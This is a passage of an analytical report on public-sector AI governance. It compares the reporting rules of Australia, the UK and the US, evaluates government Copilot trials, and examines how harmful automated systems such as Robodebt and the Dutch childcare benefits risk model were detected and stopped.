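- analysing past hiring as a whole.

OPM attached strict conditions to the second of these. The official's independent review must cover the whole application, not only the AI's summary. If officials in practice just approve what the AI suggests, or if their written reasons just repeat the AI's, agencies must treat the tool as high-impact, even if a person signs every decision. Anex-Ries criticised OPM's conclusion about applicants but welcomed the clear instructions.

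These conditions conflict with the goal of saving time, because the greatest savings come from the kind of use that OPM says is high-impact. Suppose a job has 300 applicants and an official needs five minutes to read each file, or 25 hours. If the AI picks out the relevant evidence and cuts this to two minutes per file, the official needs ten hours and may still meet OPM's test. If the official reads only the 30 files that the AI ranked highest, the work takes an hour or two, but nobody has looked at the other 270 applicants. By OPM's reasoning, the AI has then decided their cases, and the safeguards should apply.

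Agencies could find out which of these is happening by recording how often officials depart from the AI's ranking and how long they spend on each file. OPM asks for sampling and quality checks, and its model wording commits agencies to reconsider if audits show that human review is not working. But M-25-21 requires pre-deployment testing and monitoring only for high-impact tools, so an agency that accepts OPM's view will probably collect less of the evidence that could prove that view wrong.

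OPM also has a stake in its interpretation, because it has an 80-day hiring target and runs the government's recruitment software, to which it is adding AI features. Its memorandum formally leaves the decision with agencies. OPM consulted OMB but described the assessments as its own views, and stated that M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with the memorandum. But an official who has to document a decision will find it much easier to adapt OPM's model wording than to argue against it.

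### The rules in autumn 2026

None of the guidance or orders published in autumn 2026 appears to have amended M-25-21. Changes since it took effect have mainly concerned what the government buys. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) tells agencies how to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in the language models they buy. The General Services Administration then wrote rules for buying AI, which took effect on 19 October 2026. They include changes that industry groups had asked for, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

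A larger revision may follow. In early October the White House gave a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The report is due around February 2027. If OMB then rewrites M-25-21, it will have seen agencies work under the full set of safeguards for less than a year.

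### Three trials of the same assistant

Britain and Australia have published evaluations of trials, which the US pilot exemption does not require. Three of the trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. Because the product was much the same in each, the evaluations show what parallel trials can add.

| Trial | Sample | Method | Main result |
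|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government, January to June 2024 | More than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies, of whom more than 2,000 contributed to the evaluation | Surveys before, during and after the trial, with interviews and focus groups | 69% of survey respondents said they worked faster and 61% that their work was better, but only about a third used Copilot daily |
| UK cross-government trial, October to December 2024 | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | Usage data and a survey in which staff estimated the time they saved | An average saving of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it |
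| UK Department for Business and Trade, October to December 2024 | 1,000 licences, about 70% for volunteers and 30% for staff chosen at random, with about 300 people agreeing to the use of their data | Usage data, diaries, interviews, and observed tasks with and without Copilot | 72% were satisfied, but there was no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity |

The two British trials measured different things, so the large time saving found in one need not contradict the other's finding of no gain in productivity. The cross-government trial's saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a civil servant's working day, which across 20,000 people equals the working time of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. Departments that gained that much time and used it well should have been able to close more cases or answer more letters, but the trial did not measure output. The Department for Business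 and Trade did look for a gain in productivity, but it collected only limited data because this was not a main aim of its evaluation. Its failure to find a gain is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

The department also observed staff at work, whereas the larger trial relied on participants' own estimates of the time they saved. Staff with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than staff without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. People estimating their own savings would count the seven minutes and could easily miss the decline in quality. The department observed only a small number of tasks, so these results are more useful as evidence that self-reports can mislead than as a measure of Copilot's performance.

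Results also depend on who took part. Volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic about a tool than their colleagues, and people who like it may be more likely to answer a survey. If a third of participants respond and report saving 26 minutes, while the rest save only ten, the true average is about 15 minutes. The Department for Business and Trade reduced this problem by allocating some licences at random, but participants could decline to share their data, which undid part of the benefit.

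The products also differed, because Microsoft kept updating Copilot between and during the trials. AI assistants have improved so much since 2024 that none of these figures is a good guide to what a department would gain today, though the lessons about how to run a trial are less out of date.

The trials were large enough, but they lacked a randomly chosen comparison group. If more staff wanted Copilot than there were licences, a government could have allocated the licences by lottery and compared the staff who got one with those who didn't. For work that staff can count, such as closing cases, suppose one person's output typically differs from another's by 40%. Roughly 750 people in each group would then be enough to have a good chance of detecting a 6% gain. The cross-government trial had many times that number, but without such a comparison it could not show that Copilot had caused any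 change in output.

The separate British evaluation was useful because it covered a question that the larger one had not, which is the benefit Landau expected from overlap. But the trials had no common measure of time or output, so nobody can tell whether staff at the Department for Business and Trade gained less than others or whether the department measured the gains more carefully. The trials also came too close together to build on each other. Australia published its evaluation in October 2024, after the British trials had begun, and the larger British trial again relied mainly on staff self-reports. A central body could have set two or three common measures in advance and let each organisation add its own.

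All three trials tested a tool, but none compared safeguards, though doing so would have cost little more. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of respondents said they had noticed Copilot making things up. The department could have required half of its users to check every summary against the original document, then compared how many invented facts each half missed and measured how much of the time saved went to checking.

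## Whether reporting rules show which AI systems are in use

Supporters of common AI rules hope that a duty to report will show the centre what departments are doing, as GDS sought to do through its spending controls, and also help researchers and the public spot risky systems. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all imposed such a duty, but each requires a different kind of report. An Australian agency publishes a single statement about its use of AI in general. A British department publishes a record of each tool that matters to the public, much as Amsterdam and Helsinki do in their city registers. An American agency publishes an inventory of the ways it uses AI.

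### One statement for each Australian agency

Most Australian national agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement since 28 February 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote the *Standard for AI transparency statements*, and each agency applies it to itself. An agency must explain why it uses AI, classify its uses under broad headings, describe its safeguards and give contact details, but it does not have to list individual uses. A benefits agency with a fraud score would have to report that it uses AI under the compliance and fraud detection heading, but not how many such tools it has or who made them.

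In August 2025, three university researchers began looking for agencies' AI transparency statements. The DTA had published neither a list of the agencies required to publish one nor links to the statements. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) analysed 110 statements and named 30 more bodies that the policy might cover but for which the researchers could find no statement. Fourteen of the 110 bodies reported that they did not use AI, and the researchers could not tell whether another five did. One of those five, the eSafety Commissioner, wrote only that the office "may employ AI" in various functions.

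Fourteen statements left out human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that were using AI. Nineteen only repeated or paraphrased the DTA's standard. The Treasury, for instance, wrote that it did not use AI in ways that the public might interact with, or that might significantly affect them, without human intervention. A reader cannot tell whether the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, the AI affects people only slightly, or it affects them significantly but an official is involved.

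Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame the standard, which had combined three questions in one sentence. One badly drafted central rule led to the same useless answer in 19 places, a small example of a shared error. The DTA has since separated whether the public interacts with AI from whether AI significantly affects them, and agencies must now give a brief overview of each such use. The centre could correct the fault for everyone by editing one page, but agencies then had to rewrite their statements.

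Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) sorted all 2,923 sentences in 101 statements by topic in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. Every agency mentioned the regulations it complied with, but only 74% addressed the effect of AI on the public. The typical statement had 498 words, about a ninth of the length of a mobile app's privacy policy, and was just as hard to read. Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often promised that a human makes the final decision, but they rarely described how the review works or how often reviewers reject the AI's suggestions.

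Most agencies also left out systems that follow fixed rules. The Australian Taxation Office does not count these as AI because they do not infer anything from the data they receive. This fits the international definition the government uses, but Pan and colleagues point out that it leaves a gap. A developer could train a model on old benefit claims and then turn its findings into a fixed rule, such as flagging anyone whose earnings change by more than 30% in a month. The tool would keep any faults the model learned, but the agency could omit it from the statement.

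### Why the counts disagree

On 31 March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced that all 94 agencies subject to the standard had met their publishing obligations and that another 20 had published statements voluntarily. It also opened a central register linking to the statements, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended. Meanwhile, Ben Swift of the Australian National University had built a program that copies every statement daily and records any changes. By June 2026 it had found statements from 112 of 126 agencies, according to the APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*.

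| Who counted | When | Bodies considered | Statements | Bodies without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | March 2026 | 94 that it considers bound | 94, plus 20 voluntary | None |
| Weatherall and colleagues | August to November 2025 | 208 | 110 | 30 that the policy might cover |
| Pan and colleagues | November 2025 | 173 | 101 | 72 |
| APS AI Tracker | June 2026 | 126 | 112 | 3, plus 11 exempt |

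The counts differ mainly because they cover different bodies. The policy binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities outside defence and intelligence, and only encourages government bodies that are separate corporations to comply. Several of the 30 that Weatherall and colleagues named, such as the Reserve Bank and the agency that runs disability insurance, are corporations and did not have to publish a statement. The 72 missing statements in the other study are even weaker evidence of a breach. Australia has only about a hundred non-corporate entities, so a list of 173 must include many bodies that did not have to publish one.

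The DTA's own list had faults too. In November 2025 it gave the researchers a list of 92 agencies that it considered bound and fully compliant. One was a preventive health agency that closed in 2014, and the researchers could not find a website or a statement for it. They also found statements from 23 bodies not on the list, and thought that most of these should have been. The DTA has acknowledged that it did not manage to tell a few agencies about the duty until almost a month after it took effect.

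The DTA and its critics were also measuring different things. An agency meets its obligation by publishing a statement online, so all 94 could comply even if many of the statements told the public very little. The tracker's figures support the DTA on the narrow question of publication, because by June 2026 only three agencies that owed a statement had none. Nobody has checked all the statements for accuracy, and the policy sets no penalty for agencies that break the rules.

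### Copied text and late changes

Swift's program also measures how much of each statement is the agency's own writing. It strips out formatting, removes passages that also appear in another statement or in the DTA's template, and calculates the share of text that remains (APS AI Tracker, *About this tracker*). A 500-word statement scores 20% if 400 of its words also appear elsewhere. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing scored 0% in June 2026. Swift (2025) reports in *APS AI Tracker* that many agencies adopt the DTA's model statement "almost wholesale".

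A low score does not prove that a statement is false, because the same sentence may correctly describe two agencies that use the same office assistant in the same way. The program also cannot identify which agency copied from the other. But when dozens of agencies describe their safeguards in identical words, a reader comparing them cannot tell which ones have a working procedure.

The daily copies also show that some agencies update their statements late, although the standard requires a review at least once a year. The prime minister's department had a statement dated 28 February 2025, and the APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* does not record a new one until 3 September 2026. The new statement was dated 1 May 2026, which was already two months late. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces the country's privacy law, had long stated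 that it did not use AI. The APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records that on 23 October 2026 it replaced this with a list of uses that included managing regulatory cases. The change does not show when those uses began, so a reader cannot know how long the old statement had been wrong.

Other agencies have improved their disclosure. In November 2025 the Department of Social Services described its AI trials only vaguely. By September 2026 it had named its tools and published a table showing which of the DTA's requirements it had not yet met, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. It also disclosed a tool that converts handwritten applications to a compensation scheme for survivors of child sexual abuse into searchable text, which staff check against the original before making a decision. This is much more detail than the standard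 requires, though the department does not have to publish how often the tool misreads an application.

### One record for each British tool

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires much more detail about far fewer systems. It covers tools that significantly influence a decision about the public or interact with the public directly. Departments must fill in a form with a short description for general readers and a longer one for specialists. The longer one includes the supplier, the data, the role of human reviewers, how people can appeal, the risks, and how well the model performs. The government made the standard mandatory for departments and arm's-length bodies in February 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), and is extending it in phases.

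Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. Some of the 142 uses that DSIT had counted in four departments did not need a record. For example, an assistant that helps staff draft emails does not make decisions about the public or talk to them. But the 142 also included fraud detection tools, which can easily influence whether someone is paid.

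The number of records has grown since then, but it still cannot show how much AI the government uses. If a department has no record for a fraud tool, it may have no such tool, think the tool falls outside the standard, have an exemption, or be late in publishing the record. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) had to rely on a survey, which found that 37% of the bodies that replied had deployed AI and another 37% were piloting or planning it.

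In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems. The minister, Ian Murray, cited the recording standard and its online repository, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). When asked separately how many AI tools were in live use across central government, Murray replied that departments were deploying "a growing number", also according to Parallel Parliament. The government does not appear to have published a total.

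### A list of every American use

The United States has required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses since 2020, but many did not comply at first. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, identified 45 requirements in two executive orders and a law on federal AI from 2019 and 2020. They searched public sources in October and November 2022 and could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the requirements. They also looked for inventories at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had published none, including some that were clearly using machine learning.

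The 40% is a minimum, because agencies may have taken steps that left no public record. Unpublished work cannot count toward the inventories, however, because agencies were required to publish them. The failure spans two administrations, since all three measures came from President Trump's first term and the researchers checked on them during President Biden's, though Langevin cites the study as evidence about governance in the Biden years.

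Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of experts and staff, weak leadership, and vague instructions. An agency with no inventory might have had no AI, thought the order did not apply to it, or ignored the order, and outsiders could not tell which. The researchers therefore recommended that the centre state how to interpret a missing inventory. OMB now does this in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* by requiring an agency that uses no AI to notify OMB and post a notice on its website.

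Clearer instructions led to more reports, but some were still inaccurate. An earlier GAO audit covered 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them correct their inventories. The Small Business Administration did not post its first inventory until March 2026, two months after that year's deadline. FedScoop reported that the agency's inspector general then found that the inventory left out a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. The agency's managers disagreed, although the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

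### What the American totals mean

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, and agencies classified 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half.

Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, or about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the others were still being developed or bought, and agencies had retired about 9% of the total. OMB counts uses, not systems, so one product can appear many times. Versions of Microsoft's Copilot account for 102 entries.

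Estimates of the growth in reported federal AI uses from 2024 to 2025 range from about 70% to 105%. The higher figure is based on a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The totals probably differ because agencies added entries after OMB first published the 2024 figure.

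Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government used. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that it had started to report research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the growth that Brookings calculated falls from 69% to about 51%. Other agencies may have changed their reporting too, but less visibly. Agencies also differed on whether to list ordinary statistical software as AI.

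### What agencies may leave out

OMB's guidance exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from the inventory. Other agencies may leave out AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. Brookings notes that the inventories also omit any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting programme, used inside agencies.

An agency can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public, on much the same grounds that would let it refuse a freedom of information request. OMB does not accept embarrassment or a wish to hide mistakes as a reason, but the agency itself decides whether to withhold a use. The Justice Department acknowledges that its public inventory is incomplete for this reason, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

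An agency only has to certify once that it uses commercial software for any of 20 common purposes, such as drafting documents, summarising long reports, sorting emails and writing code. This sensibly keeps the inventory from filling up with entries about routine tasks such as taking meeting notes. But an officer can use the same assistant to summarise a claimant's medical file before deciding on a disability benefit. The agency must report that use separately if it has determined that the use is high-impact, but it can determine this only if it knows what the officer is doing. Pan and colleagues describe a similar gap in Australia, where agencies name Microsoft 365 Copilot in their statements but not the tasks that staff use it for.

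### What the high-impact label reveals

The American inventories have been most useful for showing how inconsistently agencies judge risk. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the 207 that agencies had marked as risky under the Biden rules, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

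Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. Within Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency removed that label from any use that was not the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency kept it on uses it described as not the sole basis. OMB could have run a similar test itself by asking different agencies to classify the same system. Outsiders could find these differences only because everyone had to report in one format. This is the best evidence that a common duty to report reveals problems, although the problem here was an unclear definition rather than a faulty system.

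Agencies also have a reason to avoid the high-impact label, because they have to answer questions about safeguards only for uses they have both deployed and classified as high-impact. In April 2026, when agencies had to bring high-impact uses into line with M-25-21 or stop using them, several changed their inventories, some by adding detail and others by removing the label. FedScoop also counted 110 uses that belonged to a type OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency had decided were not.

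Even among deployed uses that kept the high-impact label, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards. A blank answer does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Brookings counted "in progress" as missing, and agencies had filled in many of the entries before the April deadline. But the public cannot tell whether an agency forgot to fill in a field or never tested its system. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She thought the department might still be applying them but was much less confident that it was.

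### Errors and effects

The table shows what a claimant could find out if the benefits agency's fraud score is in use and the agency follows its country's reporting rules exactly.

| Question | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agency use AI to look for fraud? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the agency withholds the entry |
| What does the tool do, and who supplied it? | A brief overview, and no duty to name the supplier | Yes, in detail | Yes |
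| Has anyone tested it? | A general account of how the agency monitors its AI | A description of how well the model performs | "Yes" or "no", if the agency calls it high-impact |
| How often does it flag honest people? | No | Only if the department picks that measure | No |
| How many people has it harmed? | No | No | No |

All three countries disclose that a tool exists and roughly what it is for. This is useful because lawyers and journalists cannot ask about a fraud score they don't know exists. The British form comes closest to revealing errors, but the department chooses how to measure performance and may use a figure from before the tool went live. Such a figure would miss faults that appear only in use, such as those caused by a change in the vendor's model.

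For a high-impact system, OMB's form has fields for whether the agency tested it, whether someone independent reviewed it, whether a process exists to monitor it, and whether people can appeal. It also has a space to describe possible harms, but no field for error rates, incidents or the number of people affected. Two agencies might each receive 50,000 honest claims a year, with one using a fraud score that wrongly flags 500 of them (1%) and the other using a score that wrongly flags 5,000 (10%). Both could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about safeguards, and their entries would look the same.

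A centre that wanted reports to reveal errors could ask agencies to state, for each high-impact tool, how many decisions the tool influenced, the share in which officials rejected its output, how many appeals succeeded, and when the vendor last changed the model. Most agencies should be able to get the first three figures from their case files, and the centre could then see which of two similar tools needed attention.

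The number of appeals would understate errors in the United States, because agencies there no longer have to tell people that AI played a part in a decision. If officials reject only 2% of a tool's flags, the tool may be very accurate, or the officials may be approving whatever it suggests. Random checks by officers who have not seen the tool's score could show which, but none of the three reporting rules requires agencies to run them or publish the results.

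## How harmful systems are found and stopped

An agency can complete every report its government asks for and still run a system that harms people. Four well-documented cases show who noticed the harm, how long that took, who could stop the system, and whether anyone else changed what they were doing as a result. Some of the systems were AI in the sense that they learned patterns from past cases, but the most notorious one applied a fixed formula.

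| Case | Type of system | Period of use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed formula, not AI | Pilots in 2015, averaging ended in November 2019 | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Self-learning risk model, combined with a strict rule that officials applied | Model from 2013, rule until October 2019 | A ruling by the highest administrative court ended the rule |
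| Child welfare screening, Oregon | Statistical model built on past cases | 2018 to June 2022 | The agency's own decision |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Machine learning | Four-month pilot in 2023 | The city's own decision |

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings benefit recipients reported with those their employers reported to the tax office. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious differences by hand each year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt removed most of that work. According to the official inquiry's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the system spread a person's income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and raised a debt if the result was too high for the benefit paid. The person then had to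 prove the debt wrong.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly declares no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefit. They earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate $1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights without work. Australian law bases the benefit on what people earn in each fortnight, so the resulting debt would be false.

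A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that Robodebt was not technically AI. An agency that defines AI as the Australian Taxation Office does could therefore leave a similar system out of its transparency statement. A rule about automated decisions would cover it, since the definition in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* includes any computer system that automates all or part of an administrative decision.

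In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way payments were calculated would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that a Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing that proposal. It also found that in 2017 a Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

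The department also ignored the results of its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. It could have predicted from this that averaging would decide most cases by default, but it launched the full online system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 recipients, 76% of the people in the system.

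The public noticed the fault soon after the launch, when the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. By December 2016 the press was reporting many false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain why averaging produced them. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix practical problems, and resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that the system's rules matched the legislation. The department did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until 19 November 2019. If the fault was plain by January 2017, it took about four months from the full launch to notice and another 34 to stop.

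Several bodies could find the fault in the scheme, but few could stop it. A tribunal set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them, but each decision covered one person and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The department corrected those people's debts and kept averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials did not act on the advice or have the firm finalise it. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil in the hope of ending the case. It conceded a second case after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

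The case partly supports Landau's argument for overlap, because a second department with its own lawyers did detect the error. But those lawyers could only advise, and officials who wanted the savings controlled what Cabinet and the Ombudsman saw. More warnings would probably not have helped. A rule suspending the scheme once the tribunal had rejected, say, five debts for the same reason might have helped, because it would not have depended on the department's willingness to listen.

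The government later accepted the royal commission's recommendations in full or in principle. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, it agreed to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and an agency to audit them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications on several dozen indicators, using past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had scored high, parents lost their payments during the review, and one of the indicators was whether the applicant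 was a Dutch citizen.

The other part of the scheme was a rule written by people, which became known as "all or nothing". *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, explains that the authority could set a family's allowance to zero if officials found any error or inconsistency. A family that had received €10,000 but paid €100 too little of its own share of the costs could therefore have to repay all €10,000. The authority often refused repayment plans to parents it accused of bad intent or gross negligence.

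Nobody has cleanly separated the harm done by the model from the harm done by the rule. The parliamentary inquiry did not cover risk profiles, and Amnesty International did not blame the model for all the harm. But the rule would have ruined families even if the authority had chosen them at random. The model added to the harm by directing officials towards applicants without Dutch citizenship. It may also have reinforced the officials' severity, because it learned from applications they had marked as incorrect.

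Officials warned about the rule six years before it ended. In August 2013, staff at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment told their minister that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known they were breaking a rule. Parents wrote to him that December and again in June 2014. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the responsible state secretary regarded this as an isolated case until 2019. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, had upheld the rule for years before ending it in October 2019.

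The model's fault took longer to establish. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used nationality in a discriminatory way at least from March 2016 to October 2018. Parents were much less likely to discover this fault than the harshness of the rule, because they could see a demand for €10,000 but not the score behind it.

The delay was partly due to how responsibilities were divided. The Ministry of Finance ran the benefit and the Ministry of Social Affairs set the policy, so each minister could treat the problem as partly someone else's. The tax authority had also received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recover every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, so it had a financial reason not to find that its accusations were false. Parliament passed the law without a hardship clause for extreme cases. The government argued, in effect, that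 the authority should run like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. Officials who recognised an unfair case then had little legal room to correct it, a danger that supporters of agency discretion see in uniform rules.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and by June 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The Venice Commission (2021), which advises European governments on constitutional law, found serious failings in all branches of government but thought that the country's rule-of-law mechanisms had eventually worked. They did, but too late for the families who had lost homes or jobs.

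Other Dutch bodies were slow to change. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent months negotiating for access to a machine-learning model that the city of Rotterdam used to score people on welfare. They then ran an experiment that showed how the model cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. In May 2026 a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

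### Oregon and Allegheny County

Oregon officials dropped a child welfare tool soon after researchers found fault with a similar one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Allegheny's model estimates the risk that a child will end up in foster care, and hotline staff see the score when they decide whether to send a social worker to the family. Oregon's Department of Human Services based the procedures for its own statistical tool on Allegheny's and began using the tool in 2018. To try to reduce bias, the department changed the approach by using only its own child welfare data and adjusting the scores with a "fairness correction".

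In spring 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the Allegheny tool had at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations. On 19 May, a few weeks after the Associated Press published a review of the tool, Oregon told its staff that it would stop using its own tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that the state's spokesman said the department had long been considering a change and that the tool did not fit its new screening process. He declined to describe any disparities that had influenced the decision. Allegheny officials called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that social workers could always override the score.

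The county that the researchers had studied defended its tool, while Oregon, which had borrowed the idea, dropped its version. This looks like the learning that Volden found when US states abandoned welfare policies that had failed elsewhere, but the timing could also be a coincidence. The governor had already ordered an oversight board for Oregon's department, and a US senator from the state had been pressing it about racial bias. The department also did not explain what its "extensive analysis" had found, so another agency could not tell whether the fairness correction had failed or Oregon had preferred a different process.

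Oregon's child welfare department took about six weeks to stop using the tool after deciding to do so. It ran the tool itself and needed neither a new law nor a court ruling to stop. However, the replacement was a standard screening method that many other child welfare agencies already used, so a fault in that method would affect more agencies than a fault in the old tool.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

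Amsterdam tried to learn from the national scandal before it built a machine-learning model for its welfare system. According to the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city wanted the model to be fair and open and to avoid the earlier disasters. The model, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score based on municipal data such as addresses, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. Enforcement staff then checked the result, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. In the same entry, the city committed to decide after the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023, whether the new way of working was better for residents.

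Amsterdam abandoned its attempt to build a fair welfare AI, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary and a weaker source, reports that the early model was biased against migrants and men. After the developers corrected it, the bias shifted to Dutch nationals and women. This can happen because developers can only balance a model on past applications. A model adjusted to wrongly flag 10% of each group in old records may still wrongly flag 8% of one group and 12% of the other among next year's applicants.

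Unlike Robodebt's pilot, Smart Check's tested a question that the city had published beforehand, and a negative answer was a real possibility. It was also easier to cancel because national budget savings did not depend on it. But the city had not convinced everyone that it should build a model to score welfare applicants at all, and a test of accuracy and bias cannot settle that objection. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) describes the astonishment of Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had been informally advising the city for almost two years, when he heard of the plan in February 2023.

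### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Four famous cases may be unusual. The Data Justice Lab, a research group, searched for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61, of which 32 were in policing and justice and 12 in detecting benefit fraud. The report covers any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making, so it includes simple automation as well as AI. The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision to pause or cancel, an average of 2.4 per system.

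| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
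| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Agencies do find out that their own systems don't work, since doubts about effectiveness contributed to half of the cancellations. Outsiders mattered almost as much, and journalists were often the first to reveal that a system existed. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were bans passed by city councils, not court challenges.

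The timing is less encouraging. Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums that governments imposed in advance. Of the other 43, governments cancelled three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 (72%) after the system was in use. Of those 31, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg took a better route by asking independent outsiders to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and using their findings when it decided against the system.

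The advance bans are evidence that governments can learn from failures elsewhere. Thirteen American cities banned facial recognition because of concerns about bias and inaccuracy. Redden and colleagues credit research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who showed that the technology misidentified women and people of colour far more often than white men. But the bans also followed years of campaigning, so the research alone may not have been enough.

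The study cannot show how often harmful systems survive, because it misses systems whose harm nobody noticed. The researchers compiled their list in 2020 by asking experts and searching published material, and they accept that it may be incomplete. A tool that an agency quietly dropped after a bad test is unlikely to appear on it, while one that journalists covered is easy to find. The figures therefore probably overstate the role of the media and understate how often agencies stop a system early.

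### One shared rule or twenty separate ones

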